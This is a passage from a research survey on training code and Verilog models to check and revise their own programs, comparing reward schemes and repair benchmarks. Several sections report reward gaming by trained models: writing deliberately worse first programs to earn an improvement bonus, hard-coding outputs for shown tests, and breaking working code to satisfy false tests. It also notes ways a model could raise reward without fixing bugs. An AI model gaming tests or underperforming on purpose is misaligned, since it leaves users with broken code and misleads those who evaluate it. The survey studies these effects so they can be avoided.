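A program that passes every test has no revisions and keeps its score of 1. GRPO then compares the first attempts with one another, and compares each revision only with others in the same set.

Here is an invented example with four first attempts and four revisions of each. All four first attempts fail.

| First attempt | Own score | Scores of its revisions | MARS credit | Advantage from own score | Advantage with MARS |
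|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | +0.23 | +1.18 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.23 | −0.17 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | +1.15 | +0.51 |
| D | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −1.61 | −1.52 |

C is the best first attempt by its own score. Under MARS, the best is A, because one of its revisions passed every test. MERS with γ = 1 gives A and B the same credit, 0.5, because it averages the successful revision with A's other revisions. Among A's revisions, the correct one gets an advantage of +1.41 and the one that passes no tests gets −1.41. The revisions of B, C and D provide no training signal because the scores within each set are equal.

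MARS gives a failed attempt as much credit as a program that was right the first time if even one of its revisions passes, whether the attempt helped or hindered that revision. If each of eight revisions had a 20% chance of passing regardless of the test output, at least one would pass 83% of the time, so most failed attempts would get full credit.

*MusaCoder* (2026), another paper on GPU code, warns that rewarding the final or best turn encourages weak first attempts, and bases its own reward mainly on the first turn. MURPHY's first attempts did not get worse, however, and MARS gave better results than MERS after three attempts. With OLMo-2, an open 7B model, MARS scored 52.2% on HumanEval and MERS scored 41.9%.

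### MURPHY against multi-turn GRPO

The main comparison is with a version of GRPO in which the model also revises failed programs, but every response in an episode receives the same final reward. Both methods had the same computing budget and trained on 1,000 problems with two turns. The table shows pass@1 after one attempt and after up to three attempts.

| Model | Benchmark | Before training | Multi-turn GRPO | MURPHY |
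|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | HumanEval | 37.2 → 46.0 | 39.0 → 41.9 | 45.5 → 52.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B | MBPP | 19.9 → 29.6 | 28.3 → 33.6 | 29.3 → 39.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | HumanEval | 74.2 → 80.1 | 70.3 → 82.1 | 79.7 → 86.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | MBPP | 43.5 → 53.9 | 46.0 → 58.5 | 44.7 → 62.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | HumanEval | 90.0 → 93.5 | 89.0 → 93.8 | 92.5 → 95.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | MBPP | 52.1 → 70.9 | 51.5 → 71.4 | 53.3 → 73.3 |

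After three attempts, MURPHY led in every row, by 1.9 to 10.4 points over multi-turn GRPO. It also beat μCode in all six comparisons. But the lead isn't always due to better revision. For Qwen3 1.7B on HumanEval, revision added only 6.9 points with MURPHY, compared with 11.8 with multi-turn GRPO. MURPHY's first attempt was much better, so it had fewer failures left to fix, but its net gain was smaller even as a share of those failures, at 34% compared with 40%. On MBPP, revision added more to the same model with MURPHY, at 17.3 points compared with 12.5 for multi-turn GRPO.

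MURPHY kept its lead when the model had more attempts than the two used in training. The team tested Qwen3 4B with five attempts on LiveCodeBench, which collects recent competition problems to limit overlap with training data. On hard problems, the MURPHY-trained model led the untrained one by 3.6 points at the first attempt and 5.1 at the fifth. On medium problems, it led by 5.8 points at the first attempt and 5.9 at the fifth, so nearly all of the lead was there before any revision. Training with three turns instead of two left Qwen3 1.7B's score on MBPP almost unchanged and lowered its score on HumanEval from 86.6% to 83.9%.

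### Following test output that is wrong

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine μCode's argument with reinforcement learning. They collect episodes of up to three turns in advance, cut them off at different points, and train the model to write only the next program. The reward is the share of hidden tests the program passes. Qwen3 8B's score at turn eight on LiveCodeBench rose from 32.3% to 38.5% with this training, compared with 34.7% after single-turn reinforcement learning. The trained models kept improving beyond the three turns used in training.

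COBALT also gives the clearest evidence of how strongly these models follow test output. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two public tests in each of 184 problems, so that no correct program could pass those tests. The trained Qwen3 model's accuracy fell from 47.0% to 41.4% over eight turns, as it changed working programs to satisfy the incorrect tests.

GPT-5, acting as a judge, counted 229 such harmful changes by the original Qwen3 model and 855 by the trained one. The trained model wrote more correct programs that it could then break, but its accuracy had not risen nearly enough to explain the increase. Hard-coded answers rose from 73 to 435, even though hidden tests determined the reward. Part of the reason may be that hidden tests can miss hard-coding, since a special case for one shown input usually doesn't change the program's output on other inputs.

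Adding examples with false test results to the training data cut the harmful changes to 85. The model's accuracy then rose to 50.5% over the eight turns despite the false tests. It scored slightly lower on LiveCodeBench, perhaps because it had become less likely to act on correct feedback.

### Verilog models trained to revise

False feedback matters more in hardware, where engineers often have no trusted testbench when they write a design. In *ChipMATE*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) train two models to work without one. The first writes Verilog and the second writes a Python version of the circuit. A tool runs both on 1,000 random inputs and describes the first mismatch. Each model then has to decide whether its own code is wrong, without seeing the other's.

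During training, a golden reference provides most of the reward. There is a small bonus when a mismatch disappears and both outputs are correct, so the two models can't earn it by producing the same wrong output. As in MURPHY, several revisions start from the same point, so GRPO can compare them directly.

When the models revised freely, accuracy on VerilogEval v2 was 11.6 to 14.3 points lower than with the Verilog model alone. Yu and colleagues then added a rule that keeps a revision only if the two circuits agree on more inputs than before. With this rule, the pair beat the single model by more than 4 points. Some of that gain may come from drawing several samples on each turn rather than from revision itself.

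*RTL-Interact* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to RLEF. It trains a single model to write a design and its own testbench, run them and revise the design. A check taken from CodeV-R1, which the model does not see, then compares the final design with a reference under random inputs to decide whether it is correct. A wrong design earns 0. A correct one earns 1.5 if it passed the model's own check the first time, 1.2 if it passed after revision, and 0.8 if the model never completed a successful check of its own.

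The differences between these rewards seem to matter. On CVDP, a benchmark of larger design tasks, the 8B model scored 39.5% after SFT and 44.9% after reinforcement learning. When every correct design earned the same reward, the score was only 39.7%.

Shi and colleagues also tested revision separately from first attempts, which most of the Verilog work in earlier sections did not do. For each of 100 CVDP tasks, they gave every version of the 8B model the same failing design and its error output. Each version could revise the design once and could not run tools.

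| Version of the 8B model | New design from the task description | Revision of the failing design |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% |
| After SFT on reasoning | 23% | 19% |
| After further SFT on tool use | 27% | 26% |
| After reinforcement learning | 26% | 35% |

Reinforcement learning improved revision while first attempts stayed level, as one would expect if the model had learned to revise. The evidence is still thin. Each model gave one answer per task, and a difference of nine tasks could be due to chance. No run used blank or unrelated error output, so the model may have repaired some designs just by reading the code. The later section on RTLRepairBench compares repair with rewriting. Only 33 of the 100 designs failed because they behaved incorrectly in simulation, while 47 did not compile and 20 failed a lint check, which looks for suspicious code without running it.

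## CoCoS and simulated execution: checking code without running it

RLEF and the methods that followed it show the model which tests failed. A model that checks itself has to find the error without that help, as VeriReason's developers hoped their model would. Several teams have trained models specifically to do this, mostly on Python. They use test results to set the reward during training, but don't show them to the model when it revises its code.

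### What would count as self-checking

A convincing case for self-checking needs three things:

- Detection: the model flags its own wrong programs more often than its own right ones.
- Dependence: the change it makes depends on the error it found, and it leaves the program alone if it found none.
- Transfer: it also catches kinds of bug that did not come up in training.

Models are poor at detecting incorrect code without training for it. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and Jain (2024) collected incorrect programs that passed weak checks and were plausible under the models that generated them. Most models classified these programs as correct and often predicted the outputs that a correct program would produce. A model's chance of repairing one was often lower than its chance of solving the problem from scratch.

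Part of the difficulty may be that the errors are the model's own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which mainly uses mathematics and reasoning tasks, found that models often miss an error in their own output but correct the same error when it comes from someone else. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this happens 64.5% of the time on average across fourteen open models, and that appending the word "Wait" cut the rate by 89.3%. This suggests that the models are able to correct their own errors but often don't. For code it may matter less who wrote the error, since Gu and colleagues found that other models are just as likely as the model that wrote a wrong program to mistake it for a correct one.

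Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a model detects wrong programs. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) had the 1.5B Qwen2.5 model judge its own programs, and it was right 42% of the time. But it flagged 12% of its wrong programs and 9% of its right ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. GPT-4.1, judging the small model's programs, flagged 66% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones.

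Weak error detection can also do harm, especially when the model is already accurate. Suppose a checker flags half of the wrong programs and 30% of the right ones, and revision repairs a quarter of the flagged wrong programs and breaks a quarter of the flagged right ones. For a model that initially gets 60 of 100 programs right, revision repairs 5 and breaks 4.5, a net gain of 0.5. For a model that gets 80 right, it repairs 2.5 and breaks 6, a net loss of 3.5.

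Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) saw this in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, when they had small code models rewrite a program whenever a probe of the model's internal state signalled uncertainty. Accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points in five of six configurations. The reported changes on HumanEval are all multiples of 1/31, which suggests a test set of only 31 problems, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

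### SCoRe: why imitating corrections failed

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) introduced SCoRe. The model answers a problem, then is told that there might be an error and asked to correct any it finds. The instruction is the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

They first tried SFT on examples of corrections. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics problems, as percentages of all problems:

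| SFT examples | First attempt | After revision | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

The model in the last row never turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Kumar and colleagues call this pattern "behaviour collapse", in which the model learns to give a good first answer and then makes trivial edits or none. They also found that the mistakes in the examples, which came from the original model, differed from those the trained model makes. As training went on, the trained model corrected more of the original model's errors and fewer of its own.

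Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts fixes the mismatch but not the collapse. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward either by correcting a wrong first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. In the experiments, the model drifted towards repeating its first answer.

SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and applies a strong penalty if the first attempt drifts from the original model's behaviour, which forces the two attempts apart. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

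bonus = α × (second reward − first reward)

For example, if α = 2, the second attempt gets a reward of 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a correct answer correct, 0 for leaving a wrong answer wrong, and −2 for making a correct answer wrong.

For code, they trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval. Accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% after revision. The model fixed wrong solutions to 15.2% of the problems (about 25) and broke correct solutions to 3.0% (about 5). Before training, it had fixed 7.9% and broken 4.9%. First-attempt accuracy was slightly lower than the 53.7% measured before training, so the whole improvement came from the second attempt.

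Final accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many individual results change. Self-Refine, which prompts a model to criticise its own answer, lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, from 53.7% to 52.5%. But it repaired 9.8% of the problems and broke 11.0%, so about a fifth of the results changed.

A model that answered each problem twice in the same way, ignoring its first answer, would on average break as many answers as it repaired. SCoRe's ratio of 25 repaired to 5 broken is far from even. But the first stage of training improves the second attempt while holding back the first, so the model could also have learned to write a better second answer without using the first. Giving the model a different first program for the same problem would test whether the revision changes. The paper shows two mathematics solutions in which the revision corrects the faulty step, which is some evidence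 that the revision depends on the first answer, though only from selected examples.

SCoRe was only slightly better than the paired SFT model at repairing wrong programs written by another model, PaLM 2 (60.6% against 59.8%). But when the SFT model revised its own HumanEval programs, it broke more than it repaired. Skill at repairing other models' code is therefore weak evidence that a model can check its own.

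### CoCoS: a reward for small models

When Cho and colleagues tried SCoRe on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, training collapsed and the reward fell to zero. Before training, 93% of the small Qwen model's wrong second answers were almost identical to its first answers, compared with 32% for Gemini. If the two answers are nearly the same, a penalty that keeps the first from changing also keeps the second from changing.

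Their method, CoCoS, drops that penalty and changes the reward. If r₁ and r₂ are the shares of tests that the first and second programs pass, then

reward = γ × r₁ + (r₂ − r₁)

| First program | Second program | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails every test | Passes every test | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes every test | Passes every test | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Passes half | Passes three quarters | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
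| Passes every test | Fails every test | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

With γ = 0, the model learned to write worse first programs so that it could improve on them. With γ = 1, only the second program counts, and the model did not learn to correct itself. CoCoS uses 0.5.

Even at 0.5, a model that fails and then repairs its program gets twice the reward of one that is right both times. Any model that could repair its program more than half the time would therefore get more reward by failing on purpose. Small models can't make repairs that often. If a model mostly repeats its first program, its reward is usually half that program's score, so writing a better first program still increases the reward. The same setting might not be safe for a stronger model.

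The team trained on 374 MBPP problems and none from HumanEval or ODEX, another set of Python problems. All figures are percentages of the problems in each set.

| Model | Test set | Accuracy, first → revised | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | MBPP | 45.0 → 54.2 | 11.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | HumanEval | 29.3 → 32.3 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | ODEX | 23.0 → 28.9 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
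| Llama 3.2 1B | MBPP | 57.2 → 59.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | HumanEval | 34.1 → 39.6 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | ODEX | 23.2 → 25.1 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | MBPP | 48.2 → 60.4 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | HumanEval | 22.6 → 25.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | ODEX | 26.2 → 31.4 | 5.9 | 0.7 |

CoCoS models rarely break working code. On MBPP, a separate correction model trained with SFT repaired slightly more of Qwen's programs than CoCoS did (11.2% against 11.0%), but it broke 6.2%. CoCoS did better than that model in revision only because it broke fewer working programs.

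Repair transfers less well from MBPP to HumanEval. The Qwen model repaired 20% of its wrong programs on MBPP but only 4% on HumanEval, or about five programs out of 116. The DeepSeek model's repair rate fell from 25% to 4%. Llama repaired 8% on MBPP and 9% on HumanEval, but most of its improvement on MBPP came from better first attempts.

A larger gain from revision doesn't always mean a better final score. When the team trained DeepSeek only on its second program in a control run, revision raised its accuracy on MBPP from 36.4% to 55.4%. This 19-point gain is larger than the 12.2 points with CoCoS because the first program was worse and left more to improve, but the final score is 5 points lower.

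The published examples suggest that some revisions address the error. In one, the model had named its function `contains_duplicate`, but the tests called `test_duplicate`, so the revision renamed it. The model could spot this mismatch from the prompt, which includes the test cases but not their results. In another, the model replaced a method call that Python 3 doesn't support. Cho and colleagues don't count the repairs of each kind, so it is unclear what share of them fixed naming errors.

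### Reflection on every problem

In *ReflexiCoder*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with test rewards to write a program, reflect on it and revise it without running any code. Its score on LiveCodeBench rose from 37.75% to 52.21% when it answered once, without reflection. Reflection added about 2 points, bringing the score to 54.12%.

The model reflected exactly once on all 164 HumanEval problems and on 1,139 of 1,140 BigCodeBench problems, although the length of reflection should vary with the program if it responded to detected errors. Jiang and colleagues explain that their reward favours a correct first program followed by one brief improvement, and that reflections should ideally address matters such as readability rather than logic errors. They also show a case where a reflection corrects `<` to `<=`. However, the reported scores compare two prompts, not the same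 program before and after revision, so they don't show how many programs reflection repaired or broke.

### Predicting what the program will print

*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* trains models to check code without running it. The team first fine-tuned models on about 80 million plain-language descriptions of how Python functions run step by step. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models simultaneously to solve competition problems and predict what a given program prints. Each prediction earned +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong.

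The trained model works in a loop:

1. It writes a program.
2. For each public test, it gets only the program and the input, and predicts the output. It can't see the expected output at this point.
3. It compares its predictions with the expected outputs, then submits the program or writes a new one, for up to ten programs in total.

One problem asks whether a person typing one string could end up with another by pressing backspace in place of some letters. Pressing it on an empty line does nothing. The first program handled backspace like this:

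```python
if len(state) > 0:
    new_states.add(state[:-1])
```

The model predicted that this program would print NO for all four examples, but two of the expected answers were YES. It then found that the condition ruled out pressing backspace on an empty line, removed the condition, simulated the new program and submitted it.

Early in training, the predictions are too unreliable to learn from, so the model revises using real outputs. The team considered switching to predicted outputs later, but early trials showed no noticeable benefit, so they used predicted outputs only when testing the finished model.

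The main experiments used CWM, an open code model. "Ordinary RL" means training the model only to solve problems. Neither set of test problems was in the training data.

| | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench subset |
|---|---|---|
| Output prediction on own programs, released CWM | 57.7 | 68.6 |
| Output prediction on own programs, after training | 80.2 | 86.5 |
| Problems solved, ordinary RL | 60.8 | 61.0 |
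| Problems solved, revising with predicted outputs | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Problems solved, revising with real outputs | 65.3 | 63.8 |

Predicted outputs gave about half the gain that real outputs did. This difference is also evidence that the final programs depend on the feedback, since better feedback led to better programs. The loop doesn't help without the training. The released CWM lost 4.8 and 7.4 points when it used the loop, and the team saw models mispredict outputs and ignore the feedback.

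About two thirds of the trained model's first programs for CodeContests passed all their public tests, so a predictor that always gave the right answer to the problem, whatever the code did, would score at least roughly two thirds. The model's prediction score is higher, at 80.2%, but that figure combines right and wrong programs, and detecting errors depends on predicting what the wrong ones do.

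Stronger evidence of detection comes from an experiment without revision. The team had the model write several programs for each problem, predict their outputs and submit the one whose predicted outputs passed the most tests. This raised the share of problems solved by 2 to 8 points over submitting a single program. Since no program was revised, the gain must have come from the model telling some of its right programs from its wrong ones.

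On the private tests, the revision loop fixed the model's programs for 10.4% of CodeContests problems and broke them for 5.0%, raising accuracy from 57.8% to 63.2%. The model's first programs were less accurate than those of the model trained with ordinary RL, so 3 of the 5.4 points gained only closed that gap. On the public tests, revision fixed 17.0% and broke 1.2%, so the model was much better at satisfying the tests it could see than at making programs correct.

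### ReVeal: writing the tests instead

Simulated execution still needs someone to supply test inputs and expected outputs. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write these itself. Unlike the other models here, it also runs its tests at inference time and uses the real results to revise its code. It has to learn which inputs might expose a bug and what the right output would be.

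During training, a golden solution checks the model's tests, and only the valid ones are run. The model gets one reward for the share of its tests that are valid and another for how much its next program improves. The first reward alone would favour easy tests that find no bugs. The second also goes to the step that wrote the tests, so the model is rewarded for finding a bug that leads to a better program. The step that writes the program never receives the reward for valid tests, because that would encourage trivial code that is easy to test.

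The share of valid tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90% during training. When the tests were valid, the model judged its code correctly more than 85% of the time, though this figure again combines right and wrong programs. On LiveCodeBench, a 32B model scored 36.9% with its first program and 42.4% after up to 19 turns, compared with 36.5% for single-turn reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues report that the model fixed 10.56% of wrong programs and broke 0.18% of correct ones. A version built on a weaker model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, broke none but fixed only 3.41%.

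The Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct version stayed ahead of its untrained base model even with 128 attempts per problem, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign of new ability. But each attempt could include six turns of testing and revision, so part of the lead may come from the test runs rather than from what the model learned.

Once training ends, no golden solution is available and the system treats every generated test as valid, so it can reject a working program because of an invalid test. Stronger models have this problem too. With GPT-5.2 on LiveCodeBench, *ExeCRE* (2026) counted an average of 113.2 cases of a typical self-correction method giving misleading feedback on correct code. Estimating reliability from the consistency of outputs across many random inputs reduced the average to 14.0.

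### New problems are not new kinds of bug

All of these studies test their models on new problems, but the programs written for those problems may contain the same kinds of mistakes the models saw in training. None of the studies tests transfer to kinds of bugs that were absent from training. To do that, a team would have to keep one kind of bug out of training, such as errors in handling empty input, and then measure how often the model finds it in its own programs.

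| | Detection | Dependence | Transfer to new kinds of bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | Suggested by far more repairs than breaks | Selected examples only | Not tested |
| CoCoS | Suggested on MBPP, weaker on new problems | Selected examples only | Not tested |
| ReflexiCoder | Not shown | Unlikely in most cases | Not tested |
| Simulated execution | Shown, given tests with expected outputs | Supported by the gain from real outputs | Not tested |
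| ReVeal | Shown, but only by running code | Plausible, with no control | Not tested |

Simulated execution is the best candidate for transfer, because a model can follow a program step by step without having seen its bug before. But the model must get every step right, and the team names large multiplications and logarithms as weak points. Hardware traces would also be longer. The team's training data left out programs that took more than 10,000 recorded steps, while CodeV-R1's random test of a clocked circuit runs for 50,000 cycles. A model could plausibly trace the counter for ten cycles, but not a timer that fails after a thousand.

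## RTLRepairBench: repairing a faulty design or writing a new one

The studies of self-checking tested models on new problems but not on kinds of bug that were missing from training. Verilog repair is suitable for testing on unseen kinds of bug because researchers can plant the bugs and choose which kinds to leave out of training. But repair scores are easy to misread, because a model given a broken design and its specification can pass the tests by ignoring the broken code and writing a new design.

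### From tool output to repair pairs

Cui, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *OriGen*, used compiler errors to build pairs of broken and corrected code. They had Claude 3 Haiku, a small commercial model, describe open-source Verilog and write new code from each description. When the new code didn't compile, they gave Haiku the error message and had it try again. Each pair contained the failed code and the version that compiled.

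These pairs teach syntax repair, such as moving an assignment that Verilog doesn't allow in a particular block. Nothing in the process checked whether the corrected design worked. On 221 designs that didn't compile, 89.1% of the trained model's corrections compiled, but only 33.5% also passed simulation.

Training made the model less dependent on the compiler's message. After training, removing the message lowered the share of corrections that compiled by 6.4 points, compared with 9.7 points before. The model may have learned to spot common syntax errors without the message. But it still had the description, so it may also have written some designs from scratch instead of repairing them.

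In *CraftRTL*, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024) started from a model's small mistakes on benchmark problems. A larger language model compared right and wrong answers to the same problem, described the error, and inserted similar errors into open-source code. This produced 1,406 training examples, each with a hint about the bug. The most common errors were in joining or slicing groups of bits (15.3%), setting initial values (13.1%) and Boolean logic (12.4%).

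CraftRTL tested how the examples affected writing new designs, not repair. Adding them raised pass@1 on VerilogEval-Human from 62.0% to 68.0%. Using randomly chosen errors instead gave 59.6%, and a set five times larger with the same kinds of error gave 67.4%, so the choice of errors mattered more than the number of examples. However, the errors came from the same benchmarks that measured the gain, so the model had been trained to avoid the mistakes it tended to make on those problems.

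*Insights from Rights and Wrongs* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used assertions, statements in the code about how signals must behave, such as "`q` never exceeds 9". Claude 3.5 wrote assertions for existing designs and planted bugs in the designs. A formal tool then confirmed that each assertion held for the original design and failed for the buggy one. This produced 7,842 examples, each with a log of the failure. Another 36,650 examples had bugs that no assertion caught. Most of the bugs were wrong values or operators, and some were wrong variable names.

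The AssertSolver model has to name the faulty line and give a replacement, so it can't succeed by rewriting the whole design. It fixed 89.0% of machine-made bugs and 77.0% of 38 human-made ones. The human-made bugs may be harder, rather than AssertSolver having memorised the machine's habits in training, since OpenAI's o1-preview, which had no such training, also fell from 77.0% to 67.5%.

In *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?*, Zhu and Ranawat (2026) used a rule-based program to make one small change to a working design, then used a tool to confirm that the change broke it. Their training set, RTLRepairDataset, has 5,784 pairs of broken and working designs. In 5,403 of them, a code checker reports the fault, such as a missing semicolon or an undeclared signal. Only 381 pairs (7%) contain code that passes the checker but behaves wrongly.

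### Bugs held back from training

The matching test set, RTLRepairBench, has 459 cases built from 130 designs that do not appear in the training set. Syntactic bugs account for 374 of the cases and behavioural bugs for the other 85. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Behavioural bug | Example | Training pairs | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator swapped | `q + 1` becomes `q - 1` | 300 | 20 |
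| Reset reversed | `if (!rst_n)` becomes `if (rst_n)` | 81 | 2 |
| Equality reversed | `q == 9` becomes `q != 9` | 0 | 22 |
| Alternatives swapped | `s ? a : b` becomes `s ? b : a` | 0 | 20 |
| Logical AND and OR swapped | "both" becomes "either" | 0 | 17 |
| Number off by one | `4'd9` becomes `4'd10` | 0 | 4 |

Four of the six kinds of bug, covering 63 of the 85 cases, are absent from training. None of the six removes a statement, as in the counter with the missing wrap line. Real bugs are more varied. *VeriBugBench* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) plants 19 kinds of bug, including deleted assignments, derived from 1,298 bug-fixing changes in real projects. *HWE-Bench* (2026) uses 417 real bugs from six open-source hardware projects, and a repair may also require changing configuration and verification files.

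Zhu and Ranawat report results for six models that repaired 87.7% to 100% of the syntactic bugs, a range that reflects their decision to select models with high scores. The same models repaired between 10.6% (nine of 85) and 75.3% of the behavioural bugs.

### The same model with and without the broken code

To separate repair from rewriting, Zhu and Ranawat collected 274 LLM-written designs that compiled but failed their testbenches. They tested six models with the broken code alone, the broken code and the specification, and the specification alone. The last column of the table shows how much the broken code added to the score when the model already had the specification.

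| Model | Broken code | Broken code and specification | Specification | Effect of broken code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.3% | 81.5% | 76.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% | 71.6% | 69.0% | +2.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.6% | 51.5% | 56.9% | −5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.3% | 46.5% | 38.0% | +8.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.0% | 39.1% | 41.2% | −2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5% | 51.6% | 70.0% | −18.3 |

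GPT-5.5 produced a working design in 81.5% of 260 cases when it saw the faulty code and 76.9% when it didn't, a difference of only 12 cases. An ordinary repair benchmark would report only the scores with the faulty code (the middle column), so it wouldn't show how little the code helped. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse with the faulty code, succeeding in 141 of 273 cases compared with 191 without it, perhaps because it kept too much of the faulty design.

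A correct output can't show that the model found the bug. Suppose a model gets the counter without its wrap line and a specification that asks for a count from 0 to 9. It might trace the code, find that nothing stops `q` at 9 and add the line. But it might also write a standard counter without using the code at all, and the resulting Verilog can be the same.

Comparing the scores with and without the broken code also can't show whether a model repaired a particular design or wrote a new one. A model could repair the design when it has the code, write a new one when it doesn't, and get the same score both ways. Zhu and Ranawat therefore call the specification-only control necessary but not sufficient.

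Success with the broken code alone is more direct evidence of repair, because the model has no specification from which to write a new design. GPT-5.5's 57.3% suggests that it can often work out what is wrong from the code, though it may also have recognised some of the exercises, since the benchmark draws on public problem sets. A low score in this column is harder to interpret, because some faults are hard to recognise without the specification, such as a counter that runs to 15 when it should stop at 9.

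Most of these results use one answer per case, and the 274 failures are not independent because they come from only 112 tasks. Differences of a few points could be due to chance. The drop for Claude Opus 4.6 is large enough to be more convincing, but it comes from one model on one set of tasks.

RTL-Interact made a similar comparison in its test of revision. After reinforcement learning, its model did better when given a failing design than when given only the description, which suggests that it was repairing the design rather than writing a new one.

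Repair benchmarks also don't penalize a model that finds fault with every design, because every design in them is broken. *RTLReviewBench*, which pairs buggy designs with correct ones, found that model reviewers rarely miss bugs but often reject correct designs. Adding correct designs to a repair benchmark would show whether the model leaves them alone.

### Rewarding small repairs

The size of an edit gives some evidence of how a model reached its answer. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (*QiMeng-PRepair*, 2026) call a repair precise if it is correct and changes no more lines than the reference fix. They trained a 7B Qwen2.5-Coder model with GRPO to repair planted Verilog bugs. One version got a reward for correctness alone, and another also got a penalty for large edits.

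| Training | Correct repairs | Correct and precise | Precise share of correct repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 36.7% | 64% |
| Reward for correctness | 68.4% | 8.5% | 12% |
| Correctness with an edit penalty | 68.7% | 68.1% | 99% |

Both rewards raised accuracy by about 11 points, but the model rewarded for correctness alone learned to rewrite most of the code. A rewritten design and a one-line fix get the same reward if both pass the testbench, so nothing in that training favoured finding the bug.

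The penalty applies only to correct repairs, and only when enough of the answers in a GRPO group are correct:

reward = 1 − β × σ((edit size − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the sizes of the group's correct repairs. As in DPO, σ is the sigmoid function, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.05, a correct repair of average size gets a reward of 0.975, and one that is a standard deviation larger gets 0.963. If every answer in the group is correct, these small differences are all GRPO has to learn from, and it magnifies them by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

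A precise repair is good evidence that the model located the bug in a long design, because a fresh design would rarely match the old one line for line, but it is much weaker evidence in a four-line counter. A large edit doesn't prove that the model failed to locate the bug, since a model can find the bug and still rearrange the rest of the code.

Training for precise repair also transferred better between languages. When Ke and colleagues trained on Python repairs with the correctness reward alone, accuracy on Verilog repairs fell from 57.1% to 48.8%, but it stayed stable with the edit penalty. However, language models inserted the bugs in both the training and test sets, and the experiment did not hold out any kind of bug from training.

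### How one clock cycle reversed a result

Zhu and Ranawat also measured whether adding the specification helped GPT-5.5 repair planted behavioural bugs. With or without it, the model had the broken code and a tool's diagnostic message. They scored the same answers in four ways on the 79 cases where a formal check was conclusive.

| Scoring rule | Passes without specification | Passes with specification | Effect in points |
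|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, all 200 cycles | 60 | 51 | −11.4 |
| Simulation, first comparison skipped | 72 | 78 | +7.6 |
| Simulation after a proper reset | 71 | 78 | +8.9 |
| Formal equivalence | 71 | 78 | +8.9 |

Under the first rule, the specification seems to make the model worse at repair, but skipping one comparison out of 200 makes the specification seem to help.

The cause is that the golden design and the repaired one can start with different register values, so they disagree at the first comparison even if they behave identically after a reset. The same problem caused two of the errors in the RTLReviewBench audit.

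The counts imply that the full simulation rejected 39 repairs that the formal check proved correct and accepted one that the formal check did not prove correct. Twenty-seven of the 39 came from the condition with the specification. The model plausibly rewrote more of the code when it had the specification and dropped the original starting values, so the simulation may have penalised rewriting rather than errors.

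If this simulation were used as a training reward, 27 of the 78 correct repairs made with the specification would earn nothing. GRPO would discourage them as strongly as designs that don't work. It would also reinforce correct repairs that happened to match the golden design's starting values. A model could raise its reward by learning to match those values without fixing any more bugs. Its benchmark score would also rise if the benchmark used the same rule.

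Resetting both designs before the first comparison, as CodeV-R1's checker does, avoids most of these errors. With this reset, simulation agreed with the formal check on every one of the 79 cases. Across all 85 cases, simulation still rejected three repairs that the formal check had proved correct.

Testbenches also miss bugs. Meng and colleagues found that the original testbenches of 45 open-source projects exposed an average of 36.0% of planted faults. Extra inputs written by a language model raised this to 39.5%. Some of the undetected changes may be harmless, but where a testbench misses a real fault, a model could earn the full reward for returning the broken design unchanged. *REFORGE* (2026), a system that uses language models to repair RTL, therefore keeps separate evidence on whether a repair works, whether it preserves other behaviour and whether it is secure.

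### Training on one kind of bug and testing on another

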